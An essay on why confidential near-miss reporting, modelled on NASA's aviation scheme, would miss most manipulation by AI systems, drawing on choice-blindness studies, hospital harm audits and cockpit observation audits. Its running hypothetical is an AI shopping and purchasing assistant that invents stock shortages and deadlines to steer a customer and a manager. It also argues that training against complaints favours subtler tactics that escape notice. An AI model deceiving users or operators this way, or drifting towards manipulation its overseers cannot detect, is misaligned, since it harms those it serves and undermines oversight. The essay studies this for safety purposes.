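# Why near-miss reporting fails for manipulation its victims do not notice

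## How near-miss reporting works and what it asks of the reporter

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In near-miss reporting, people who came close to an accident describe what happened so that others can avoid repeating it. They usually report in confidence and with some protection from punishment. Aviation has the best-known scheme. Railroads, hospitals, fire services and chemical plants have their own, and there are now proposals for one in artificial intelligence.

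All of these schemes depend on somebody noticing the event. Somebody often notices when an aircraft strays into the wrong airspace. Manipulation, meaning influence that steers a person's beliefs or choices by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning, is harder to notice. A manipulated person may remember only having made a decision. Whether a scheme built for pilots could get useful reports from such a person depends on what reporters have to do.

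Definitions of a near miss vary. ISO 45001, the international standard for workplace safety, treats it as an incident in which nobody suffers injury or illness, and most researchers do much the same, according to OSHwiki, a workplace-safety encyclopedia run by a European Union agency. Others also count hazards that have not yet led to an event, such as an unsafe act. The US aviation scheme accepts reports of both kinds. The question about manipulation concerns events, namely attempts to steer somebody, whether they succeeded or failed.

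### A crash and the near miss before it

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport in Virginia on instruments. The crew had misunderstood their clearance, the controller's permission for the approach, and descended to 1,800 feet before it was safe to fly that low. The plane hit a mountaintop and everyone aboard died. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach, narrowly missed the mountain and landed. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to that discovery.

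The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, started a voluntary reporting program in 1975. It decided that people would report more freely to somebody else, so NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports on April 15, 1976, and the FAA paid for the system. About 400 reports a month came in at first, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The monthly figure now generally exceeds 10,000, and the total has passed 2.3 million. NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) lists 11,992 reports for June 2026, just under half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots and the rest from flight attendants, private pilots, controllers, mechanics and others.

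Near misses are worth the paperwork partly because they are much more common than accidents, though how much more is hard to determine. The industrial-safety writer H. W. Heinrich gave a much-quoted ratio of 300 near misses to 29 minor injuries and one major injury. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for Indian intensive-care units, warns that this "law" was only an estimate. *Understanding nurses' experiences with near-miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* cites a figure of about 7,700 near-miss errors for every serious medical accident. The two figures come from different fields and count different things, so neither would transfer to a new field. By either figure, though, an organization that waits for accidents has few cases to study.

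The other reason is that the witnesses survive. The earlier crew could explain what they had taken their clearance to mean, but nobody could ask the crew of Flight 514, who had died. NASA considers such explanations the main value of its database. NASA's *Pilot / Controller Communications* (2022), a set of 50 reports, opens with a warning that the number of reports on a problem does not measure how common the problem is. The number only sets a minimum. If 881 reports of a certain deviation arrive in a year, at least 881 such deviations probably happened.

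### One report, from the cockpit to the newsletter

In *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID essay on incident reporting for AI, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's license, describes filing one of these reports. He was flying in California near Class B airspace, the zone around a major airport that pilots may enter only with a controller's explicit permission. The controller told him to remain clear, but another radio call blocked part of the transmission. Accascina thought he had been cleared to enter and flew through a corner of the zone. Nothing came of it, but he sent a report to NASA.

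Two analysts screen a form like his within five working days. The staff are pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA bars them from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time. If the report describes a continuing hazard, such as a defective navigation aid or a confusing procedure, they can send an alert without names to whoever has the authority to fix it. NASA cannot order a repair. After a 2023 alert about taxiway markings in Los Angeles, an airport representative replied that the airport would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

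The analysts combine several reports of one event into a single record and sometimes telephone the reporter to clear up a detail. The reporter's name and address are on a strip at the top of the form, which NASA stamps and returns as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. When they select a report for full analysis, the analysts remove every other detail that could identify someone, code the event by type and cause, and add the record to a public database. NASA then destroys the original. CALLBACK, a free monthly newsletter, prints excerpts from some of the reports in the reporters' own words.

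The legal protection is narrower than the word "immunity" suggests. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the terms. The FAA promises not to seek the reports or use them in enforcement, with exceptions for crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on to the authorities with the names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still investigate and can still find that the pilot broke a rule. What it gives up is the penalty. It will impose no fine and no suspension of the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

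- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and nothing that shows a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days.

Under that last condition, the ten days run from the violation, or from the date when the person "became aware or should have been aware" of it. A pilot who learns of a mistake a month later, and had no reason to know sooner, can therefore still file in time, but one who never learns of it has no date to count from and no reason to file.

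### Four steps, and the one that protection helps

A near miss gets reported only if the event happens, someone notices it, that person judges it worth reporting, and they file a report. These four steps describe the reporter's part, though companies sometimes divide the process more finely. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003), which drew on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites, uses seven stages to find the weak links in a whole program.

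Noticing a mistake in the cockpit is often harder than it looks. In the August 2026 newsletter, a private pilot following the California coast realized, without a call from a controller, that the plane had entered the inner part of the Class C airspace at Monterey, a controlled zone around a less busy airport. The pilot turned back after half a mile and about a minute. Another pilot in the same issue drifted into Class B airspace near Tampa while talking with a friend by radio about a drone, and noticed only afterward.

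Some pilots find out about a mistake because someone tells them. Two pilots returning to an airport beside Bradley International in Connecticut took a controller's silence as permission to fly through the Class C zone there, and landed without trouble. The tower later told them they might have broken the rules. NASA's record lists the event as detected by the flight crew in flight, which is hard to reconcile with either pilot's account. A 2018 issue of NASA's newsletter describes an airline captain who had corrected a late turn after takeoff. When a controller mentioned a possible deviation, the captain thought it over and could find no mistake. After landing, the captain learned that the plane had crossed the prohibited airspace that protects the White House.

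Accascina does not say how he discovered his error. He thought he was doing what the controller had told him, so someone or something else presumably alerted him to the mistake.

Misheard clearances are easy to miss in this way. Pilots repeat each instruction back so that the controller can catch mistakes, but Monan (1991), in *Readback Hearback*, found that in NASA's reports controllers repeatedly missed the wrong number and pilots took the silence as confirmation. In one case the controller told a pilot to descend to 7,000 feet and the pilot read back 5,000. The plane had descended to 5,700 feet, about two miles from a 5,687-foot mountain, when the controller noticed. The radio tapes later showed what each had said. An FAA handout for private pilots, *The Clearance You Expected to Hear*, describes how such errors grow. The pilot expects a certain instruction, hears the radio call as matching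 it, and stops verifying because "everything still feels normal."

Aviation has other ways of catching what a pilot misses. Controllers watch radar, alarms warn of terrain and traffic, and flight recorders log the aircraft's movements. National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) discusses voluntary reports alongside recorder data and notes from observers who ride in the cockpit. It calls the reports vital because people throughout the system can detect and describe anomalies, but warns that automation may change what those people can observe. Recorders may also miss relevant details, such as the button presses that would show whether the pilot had selected the autopilot's logged mode. The committee says airlines may need to ask different people different questions and collect more digital data to fill the gaps.

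Many events are noticed but never reported. According to an FAA guide to the database, whether someone files can depend on how severe the incident seemed, how motivated they are, and whether they have heard of the scheme. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* reports a survey of 2,200 operating-room nurses in China, of whom 1,551 said they had observed at least one near miss in the past year. Only 478 of those nurses (30.8%) had formally reported one. The survey measures what happens between noticing and filing, so it cannot count near misses that no nurse saw.

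NASA's confidentiality and the FAA's waiver affect the last step. They remove a reason for keeping quiet, since a pilot who files does not hand evidence to the regulator and, within the limits above, is not penalized for the mistake. They arguably also affect the third step, because a pilot with little to lose may decide that a small slip deserves a report. But these protections matter only to a pilot who already has an event in mind. The newsletter might help pilots notice events, since a pilot who has read about a blotted-out clearance may listen more carefully to the next one, but it can do this only for hazards that somebody has already noticed and described.

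### What a near miss of manipulation would be

Suppose a woman asks a store's AI shopping assistant for a dishwasher, and it tells her that only two of the more expensive model remain, although the warehouse holds forty. She feels hurried and buys one. She is the target, the person whose beliefs or choices the manipulation would steer. Had the assistant told her, correctly, that the expensive machine uses half the water, it might have influenced her just as much, but through her reasoning. The definition does not require the software to have intentions of its own. Scholars disagree about whether influence has to be hidden to count as manipulation.

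The same assistant could also work in a company's purchasing office, where it picks suppliers and a manager approves each order. The manager is an operator, someone who runs or supervises a system or approves what it does. If the assistant's summary contains an invented deadline, and the manager hurries a doubtful order through because of it, the manager is also a target. The stakes are higher than in the dishwasher case because the company relies on the manager's approval to stop bad orders.

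A near miss in manipulation is an attempt that the target noticed in time or that failed for some other reason. The shopper might check the store's stock page, see forty machines and close the chat. Like a pilot who saw the mountain in time, she would know she had something to report, and she could fill in a form that evening with what the assistant told her, what she found and why she had looked.

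She might also believe every word about the shortage and then choose the cheaper model because the expensive one does not fit her kitchen. That is also a near miss, since the attempt failed, but she does not know that anyone tried to manipulate her. Or she might buy the expensive machine and hear about the other thirty-nine a week later from a friend who works at the warehouse. By then she has spent the money, so the event is no longer a near miss, but she can still report it, as the two pilots at Bradley did after the tower spoke to them.

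Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on Accascina's essay at CircleID, points out that air traffic controllers can see what is happening without a report. He argues that an AI oversight body that relies on companies to volunteer evidence has nothing similar. Only the conversation with her friend could alert the shopper, because otherwise she has just a receipt, a working dishwasher and a memory of choosing it.

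## The argument that successful manipulation leaves its target nothing to report

The shopper who bought the expensive dishwasher reported nothing because, as far as she knew, nothing had happened. Her case illustrates the argument against relying on near-miss reporting to detect manipulation. People can report only what they notice, and manipulation usually works only while its target does not notice it, so most successful manipulation will never reach a reporting system, however well the system protects people who report.

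The claim that manipulation depends on going unnoticed is contentious.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about manipulation online, define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey of the debate, cites an early version of the idea by Alan Ware, a political theorist who argued in 1981 that the target does not know or understand how someone is influencing her. This view fits the shopping assistant. It also explains why manipulation seems to work against reason, since people can't weigh an influence they don't know about.

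Guilt trips are harder to reconcile with this argument. In the encyclopedia's running example, Irving wants Tonya to do one thing and she plans to do another. He might exaggerate the advantages of his option or make her doubt her own judgment, and both tactics rely on stealth. But he might also nag her, make her feel guilty, or let her know that he will sulk if she refuses. Tonya would almost certainly notice these tactics, but most people would still call them manipulation.

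Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intentions have to be hidden. This fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend, but not a teenager nagging for a new phone, whose parents know what the teenager wants. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can also deny that open cases are manipulation. If Tonya recognizes the guilt trip and gives in, they can say, either she could not resist and Irving coerced her, or she could have resisted and acted on a bad reason. Others widen the definition of manipulation. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covers both deception and tactics that play on a supposed weakness of the target.

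The argument about reporting does not depend on settling this dispute. If manipulation is hidden by definition, targets trivially fail to notice it, and a safety office learns nothing about how many people somebody has steered. The argument instead needs the causal claim that noticing an attempt usually spoils it. Open pressure is an exception. If a companion chatbot tells a user how lonely it will be when she logs off, she can describe that on a form, whether or not she stayed.

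The causal claim is plausible for tricks. A shopper who knows that the warehouse holds forty dishwashers has no reason to hurry. The claim also has some experimental support. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), people who saw live labels on a chatbot's manipulative tactics shifted 78% less toward its hidden goal than people who did not. But the paper also cites earlier work in which people recognized manipulation without changing their behavior, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. So the strongest defensible claim is roughly that manipulation usually fails when its target notices it.

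### What people can say about their own reasons

A classic study gives reason to doubt that the shopper could work out what had happened by later asking herself why she bought that machine. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes how 52 passersby in a store took part in what looked like a consumer survey. They examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row, chose the best, and explained their choice. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

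In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", before a word-association task. When the researchers later asked them to name a detergent, students who had learned that pair were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, learning the words doubled the average frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When somebody suggested that the words had affected their answers, about a third agreed that they probably had. For some of the words, though, far more students said they had been influenced than could have been.

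Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons consult a theory about what would plausibly cause such a choice, not a record of how they decided. They are right when the theory happens to be right. One piece of evidence is that people who had only read a description of an experiment named much the same causes as those who had taken part. If this is correct, the shopper will explain her purchase much as a stranger would, by saying that she needed a dishwasher and this one had good reviews.

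A theory of that kind can also produce false alarms. Students read a harrowing passage from a John Updike novel, some of them without its description of a baby's messy crib. The two versions moved readers equally, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the emotional impact.

The evidence has weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. They looked for situations in which people would be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly. The cues may also have been only one cause among several, so a student who credited her mother's detergent could have been partly right. And the studies do not rule out that people could do better, for instance with coaching and a warning to watch their thoughts as they decided.

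Later attempts to test the theory were held up by arguments over what counts as introspection, and those arguments continue. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stockings study, contends that skeptical readings of the study mistake what introspection is supposed to be about. One could say, for example, that the shoppers knew which stockings seemed best to them and were wrong only about why. That would leave much of self-knowledge intact, but it would not help a reporting system, which depends on people knowing why they chose as they did.

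### Swapped faces and swapped jam

The stockings study shows an error only in the group, because any one shopper might have had her own reason for choosing the right-hand pair. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect errors in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, on some rounds, asked for the reasons. In three of those rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

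Participants caught only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% including those they mentioned in an interview afterward. Swaps between very different faces were caught no more often overall than swaps between similar ones. The rest of the time, people accepted the wrong face and explained why they had picked it, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde might say she liked the dark hair. A few explanations fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photo was not smiling. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

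To find what might give the false explanations away, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) then compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones from a new group of participants, in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. They expected huge differences in certainty, detail and emotion. After a standard correction for testing many things at once, no difference was statistically significant, although the same methods easily separated men's explanations from women's. A person who defends a choice fluently and in detail may therefore never have made it, and someone reading the explanation could not tell.

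The effect also occurs with taste. Jarrett (2010), in *What do I want?*, describes a version that Lars Hall and colleagues ran at a market stall, where shoppers chose between two jams and then tasted the rejected one in place of their favorite. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, fewer than 20% noticed the switch. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* put the usual detection rate in earlier studies at 20% to 35% of participants.

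The choice blindness experiments are an imperfect model of manipulation because the participants made up their own minds and were tricked only afterward. The shopper was influenced before she decided, and she received exactly the dishwasher she had asked for. The experiments cannot show how often people miss that kind of influence, but they do suggest that a sincere, confident explanation is poor evidence that nothing interfered.

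### Did they fail to notice, or fail to say so?

A more damaging criticism is that the researchers may have mistaken silence for blindness, because in most of these experiments nobody told participants to speak up about a mismatch. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), a study from Tübingen in Germany, tested this with 41 people who chose between photographs on a computer. Eight of the 30 rounds contained a swap. Participants spoke up about 56% of the swaps at the time. After the experimenters told them about the swaps and gave them a sheet showing all the pairs, they correctly identified 84%. The ten people who had said nothing during the experiment identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. Participants' pupils also widened when the wrong picture appeared, including in rounds where they said nothing.

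Nine of the ten silent participants had noticed the wrong pictures but assumed they were part of the experiment. Most of those who spoke up only sometimes said they had thought they pressed the wrong key. *Thinking and Intelligence*, a psychology textbook, reports that most people who detected a switch in the original study also put it down to a technical error.

The memory test probably overstates how much people noticed. Once they knew about the swaps, some may have worked out from memory which pictures they would not have chosen. But 30 of the 41 had mentioned the changed pictures before anyone explained the experiment, which is hard to explain if they had not noticed the swaps. The setup may have made noticing easier, since participants saw each wrong picture for five seconds and encountered eight swaps, compared with three in the 2005 study. Other studies found less hidden awareness.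 Fewer than half the shoppers at the jam stall said they had suspected anything, even after learning the truth. *This is the person you selected* (2014) cites an experiment with eyewitness lineups in which 39.8% of participants remained unaware of the switch when asked afterward. People who notice but say nothing seem to account for a good part of apparent choice blindness, though not all of it, and their share varies with the setup.

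Whether people speak up also depends on whom they would be correcting. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) staged a fake Windows error partway through a face-choosing task. An actor playing the researcher then fixed it, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills. On the next swap, 44% of participants with the incompetent researcher clicked a button saying they had chosen the other card, against 11% of those with the competent one. The difference was no longer statistically significant by the last swap. In two more experiments, a stranger's remarks in the waiting room and the wording of a welcome message had similar short-lived effects. Marchant and colleagues could not rule out that the cues changed people's willingness to report an error as well as their expectation of one. If AI systems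 have the same effect, users will report least about the assistants they consider most capable.

### The arithmetic of reporting

The dispute over choice blindness is about where reports get lost, and a formula makes it easier to see why that matters. Given that an attempt at manipulation has happened, the probability that the target reports it is:

P(report) = P(notice) × P(judge reportable, given noticed) × P(file, given judged reportable)

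The formula is an accounting identity that holds whenever people report only what they have noticed and thought worth reporting. Its average over all events is the capture rate, the share of events that the system records. Since none of the three factors can be greater than 1, the capture rate cannot exceed the smallest of them. If targets notice 15% of attempts, the system will capture at most 15%, even with perfect incentives to report.

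Reporting rates are lower under real incentives. In the survey of Chinese operating-room nurses, 30.8% of those who had observed a near miss had formally reported one. That figure counts nurses, not events, but it can serve as a rough estimate of the second and third factors combined. If 15% of events are noticed, the capture rate is about 4.6%. Getting everyone who notices to file would more than triple the number of reports, which might well be worthwhile, but 85% of events would still go unrecorded.

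The two readings of choice blindness lead to different remedies. In the Tübingen experiment, participants spoke up about 185 of the 328 swaps, and mentioned or later recognized 302 in total. If all 302 count as noticed, people reported 61% of what they noticed, and better encouragement could in principle have raised the share of swaps reported from 56% to 92%. If the 2005 participants were as blind as they seemed, no encouragement could have raised their share above 26%. For manipulation by AI, it therefore matters a great deal whether users feel nothing or feel something and don't report it. One volunteer in an early trial by Smith and colleagues described a state in between: "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how." That user had noticed something but would have struggled to describe it on a report form.

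A low capture rate would be tolerable if it stayed the same, because the number of reports would still rise and fall with the number of events. The trouble comes when it changes. Suppose that everyone who notices an attempt considers it reportable, and that over two years the numbers look like this:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at manipulation | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that targets notice | 30% | 5% |
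| Share of noticed attempts that they file | 50% | 100% |
| Reports | 150 | 100 |
| Attempts that go unnoticed | 700 | 1,900 |

The people who run the scheme have persuaded every user who notices an attempt to report it. Reports have fallen by a third, yet attempts have doubled and unnoticed attempts have nearly tripled. NASA's rule that reports set only a minimum still holds, since there were at least 100 attempts, but that minimum fell while the actual number rose. This happens whenever the capture rate shrinks by a larger factor than the number of attempts grows. Here the capture rate fell to a third, from 15% to 5%, while attempts only doubled.

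### Clumsy attempts get corrected first

The fall in noticing from 30% to 5% is invented, but reporting could itself lower the share of attempts that people notice. People are more likely to notice a clumsy attempt than a skillful one, so clumsy attempts will be overrepresented in the reports. Suppose an assistant makes 500 clumsy attempts, of which users notice 60%, and 500 skillful ones, of which they notice 4%. If users report everything they notice, the company receives 300 reports of clumsy attempts and 20 of skillful ones, so clumsy attempts make up 94% of the reports but only half of all attempts.

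The developers then study the reports, as a safety program should, find out what the blatant cases have in common, and eliminate nine tenths of the blatant attempts. The next batch contains 30 reports of blatant attempts and 20 of subtle ones. Reports have fallen by 84%, from 320 to 50, while attempts have fallen by 45%. The attempts that users did not notice, which are the most likely to have worked, have fallen only from 680 to 500.

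The company has still done some good in this example, but the number of subtle attempts has stayed the same and could grow. If the developers keep training the assistant to increase sales while penalizing whatever customers complain about, the training favors tactics that sell without drawing complaints. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the assistant has no wish to hide.

Smith and colleagues deliberately made a chatbot's manipulation harder to notice, as such a process might do by accident. In their early trial, the chatbot was often so heavy-handed that the 12 volunteers recognized what it was doing. The researchers made it subtler for the main experiment because a warning adds little when people can already see the manipulation. Feedback from a dozen people who had noticed was enough to guide that change.

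The strength of the selection argument depends on what the developers correct. If they only stop the assistant from using the phrase "only two left", subtler versions of the tactic will survive. If they discover that the assistant invents shortages because its training rewarded expensive sales, and they remove that reward, the subtle attempts may disappear along with the blatant ones, and even an unrepresentative set of reports would have been useful. But no one can tell from the reports alone which correction the developers made, because complaints fall either way.

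### Second thoughts, bystanders and patterns

Targets sometimes realize later what happened to them, as the shopper did when she heard from her friend at the warehouse. In the formula, later realization counts as noticing, so it raises the ceiling, though by how much is uncertain. The Tübingen participants recognized most of the swaps afterward, but only after somebody had told them that there were swaps and shown them the pictures. Outside a laboratory, a target seldom gets that kind of help. Realization may also become less likely with time, since a shopper who has come to love her dishwasher has less reason to wonder about the sale. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites earlier experiments in which people's preferences shifted after they received the wrong item.

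Bystanders can also notice attempts that the target misses. If a target has a 5% chance of noticing an attempt and a colleague has an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one of them notices is 14.5%. The purchasing manager works in an office, where somebody might telephone the supplier and learn that the deadline does not exist, while the shopper was alone at her screen. A bystander also needs information that the target lacks, such as the warehouse friend's knowledge of the stock. In the studies that Nisbett and Wilson describe, outsiders who knew only the general situation made the same mistakes about causes as the participants.

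The strongest objection to the argument is that a safety office may not need many reports. An AI system can use the same tactic on very many people, and one of them may notice it. If 5,000 users are told of the same invented shortage, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 99.3%. A single detailed report could lead an investigator to check the assistant's instructions and the stock records. NASA's hazard alerts likewise don't depend on an estimate of how common a hazard is. A capture rate far too low for measuring how often manipulation happens may therefore still be high enough to discover a particular tactic.

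But that one report has to stand out from the mistaken ones. Some people suspect manipulation where there is none, just as Updike's readers credited a passage that had made no difference. In the online experiment by Marchant and colleagues, participants claimed a swap in 2% to 4% of the rounds that had none, and slightly more often when the researchers seemed inexperienced. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 conversations are manipulative, that users notice a fifth of those, and that they wrongly suspect 3% of the rest. The office would receive 20 correct reports and 297 mistaken ones. When manipulation is this rare, encouraging everyone to be more suspicious could easily bury the correct reports. An investigator could still look for recurring complaints, but that becomes harder if the system tailors its tactics to each user.

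Large numbers of users help only if at least a few of them can notice the tactic. None of the 52 people who examined the stockings mentioned the stockings' position, and another 5,000 probably would not have produced a useful report. Nisbett and Wilson had not been looking for the effect and found it by counting which pair people chose.

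## Aviation and hospital reports checked by outside observers

An outsider can test a safety system by establishing what happened and comparing it with what the people involved noticed or wrote down, much as Nisbett and Wilson tested their shoppers' explanations. Medical reviewers have done this for hospitals, trained observers have done it for airline cockpits, and accident investigators have done it for pilots who lost track of which way was up.

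The aviation and hospital cases provide measured figures for how much people miss, whereas the figures in the dishwasher example were invented. However, nobody in these cases was manipulating anyone.

### Harm that hospitals did not record

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) audits federal health programs. It took a national sample of 770 patients who left the hospital in October 2018 and were on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. Reviewers read their medical records and identified 299 events in which care had harmed a patient. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting or other surveillance systems had picked up each one.

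HHS OIG published the results in July 2025 in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Hospitals answered for 266 of the events, of which they had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%. HHS OIG could not determine whether hospitals had captured the remaining 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The share that hospitals missed is therefore between 49% and 65%.

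TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists the reasons hospital staff gave for the missed events. The right-hand column matches each reason to a step in reporting: noticing an event, judging it reportable, or filing a report.

| Reason | Share of missed events | Step that probably failed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff did not consider the event to be harm | 46% | Judging |
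| Staff could not distinguish it from the patient's disease | 20% | Noticing |
| The hospital did not normally record such events | 16% | Judging |
| The system should have captured it | 8% | Filing |
| It happened after the patient had gone home | 4% | Noticing |

(Fierce Healthcare gives 18% for the third reason.) On this reading, judgment accounts for 62% of the missed events and failure to notice for only 24%, which makes the hospital figures hard to cite as proof that people don't notice things. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, in Becker's Hospital Review, mentions several hospitals with criteria so narrow that staff were required to disclose an event only if it led to serious injury or death.

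But noticing an event is hard to separate from judging it. A nurse who thinks of heavy bleeding after an operation as a known complication sees the bleeding without seeing it as something that might have gone differently. The shopper who read that only two dishwashers remained, and took this for ordinary stock information, was in much the same position. The reasons the hospitals gave are also partly secondhand, since they answered in 2023 about events from 2018, and some respondents were probably guessing what a colleague had thought.

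Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. Patients could not be relied on to report what hospitals missed, because hospitals had told them about only a third or so of the events, according to TechTarget. A patient who is recovering slowly may not know that a mistake is the cause.

Reviewers can miss events too. *Predictive values of trigger tools*, a 2025 review of such methods, calls record review the accepted "gold standard" but warns that one method can miss events that another finds. Reviewers depend on what the staff wrote in the chart. They can infer from a recorded transfusion that a patient bled, even if nobody called the bleeding an incident. If the staff wrote nothing down, the reviewers will miss the event as well, and the true capture rate will be lower than the measured one.

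### From 86% missed to 49%

In a similar earlier study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), physicians identified 302 harm events among 780 Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. Hospitals supplied information on 293 of these events, and staff had reported 40 of the 293, or 14%. They had reported only two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability.

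The two figures in the fall from 86% to 49% do not measure the same thing. In a companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), HHS OIG writes that the fall "suggests improvement" in reporting, which may well be right.

The 2012 figure covers incident reporting systems, in which staff fill in forms, and specialized systems for things like infections and medication errors. The 2025 figure also counts "other surveillance systems", which accounted for much of the total. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals flagged 54% of the 94 captured events through a review of medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients. In 2012, HHS OIG treated record review as a separate method that hospitals used alongside incident reports.

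Most of the apparent improvement since 2012 could have come from hospitals reading their own charts. Without the 54% of captured events that record review flagged, about 43 remain, or roughly 16% of the 266, compared with 14% in 2012. Staff may also have reported some of the events found by record review, so 16% is not an estimate of the share they reported.

A smaller difference is that the 2012 results have no "unclear" category. If the unclear events of 2025 were all misses, the later rate would be 65%. HHS OIG also warns in its overview *Adverse Events* that changes in its methods and in the Medicare population rule out a direct comparison of the two periods' rates of patient harm. Hospitals probably now know about more of the harm they cause, but it is uncertain whether nurses and doctors report more of it.

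The 2012 study contains some evidence that reporting can be improved. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. Hospitals often train staff to report falls. HHS OIG interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals, none of which kept a list of events that staff had to report, so a nurse who dealt with catheter infections every week had little reason to think of one as an incident. Administrators also said that staff had not reported a quarter of all the events even though they commonly reported events of that kind. HHS OIG calculated that reporting those events would have raised the capture rate from 14% to 38%.

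Falls are also easy to see, however, because they happen at one moment and leave the patient on the floor. Some administrators worried that underreporting pulls money toward such events and away from slower ones that are harder to detect, such as blood clots. The same bias left the shopping assistant's developers with reports mostly of clumsy attempts. The falls figure therefore can't show how much training would help with events that nobody sees happen.

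### An observer on the jump seat

Medical reviewers arrive after the event and have to rely on the chart, but airlines have used observers who watch the flight as it happens. In 1994 Delta Air Lines and researchers at the University of Texas wanted to know whether pilots used their training on ordinary flights. They could not learn this from check flights, because pilots fly by the book when an examiner is watching. So they sent observers to ride on the jump seat, a spare cockpit seat, during scheduled flights. The method became known as the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA).

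The obvious difficulty is that a pilot can see the observer. Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, explain that crews had to believe nothing would happen to them as individuals, or they would put on an "angel performance" and the audit would find nothing new. FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), the regulator's guidance for airlines, describes the precautions in detail:

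- Management and the pilots' association sponsor the audit together, and any crew can turn an observer away without giving a reason.
- Observers record no names, flight numbers or dates, and they decline to comment on a crew's performance even if the crew asks.
- They speak up only if they think the flight is in serious and immediate danger.
- They make brief notes in the cockpit and fill in the full form later, with a written account of the flight.

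Most observers are active pilots from the same airline who have had two or three days of classroom training and one or two practice flights. The FAA suggests that 10% to 20% should come from outside the airline, because an airline's own staff are often "blind" to familiar hazards. An analyst then compares each observer's codes with the written account, and a group of people who know the aircraft checks the results against the airline's manuals. If an observer has recorded an error because a crew omitted a callout that no manual requires, the group deletes it.

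Merritt and Klinect drew on 4,532 of these observations, from 25 audits between 2002 and 2006. Observers recorded 13,675 crew errors, about three per flight, and roughly 80% of flights had at least one. Most errors were minor, and about a quarter led to another error or put the aircraft in a less safe state.

About 45% of the errors "went undetected or were not responded to by the flight crew". This figure includes both errors that crews missed and errors they noticed but did not act on. For example, a crew might set the wrong altitude and never notice, or it might skip a checklist item, know that it had, and carry on because the item seemed unimportant. Some of the recorded errors were deliberate shortcuts, which pilots almost certainly noticed. The share that crews did not detect is therefore an unknown part of the 45%.

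Pilots do ignore things they have noticed. In the same data, about 5% of flights involved an unstable approach, in which the plane is too fast, too high or otherwise outside the limits for landing. Only 5% of those crews broke off the approach and went around. The rest landed, although Merritt and Klinect say they knew they were outside the limits. Pilots could in principle report all of these landings, if they thought them worth reporting.

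### Three views of the same flight

The FAA compares the audits with two other sources of safety data. Flight recorders give the "airplane perspective", and voluntary reports to NASA's confidential scheme or an airline's own program give the "pilot perspective". In the audits, an observer adds the view of a neutral third party.

A recorder program flags a flight when a value such as speed passes a set limit, and a pilot files a report when an event seems to deserve one. An observer records the whole flight, even when it goes well, so the airline knows how many flights were observed as well as how many had a problem. If observers see unstable approaches on 16% of a representative sample of flights, the airline can estimate how common they are across all its flights. It could not get that estimate from reports alone, however many it had.

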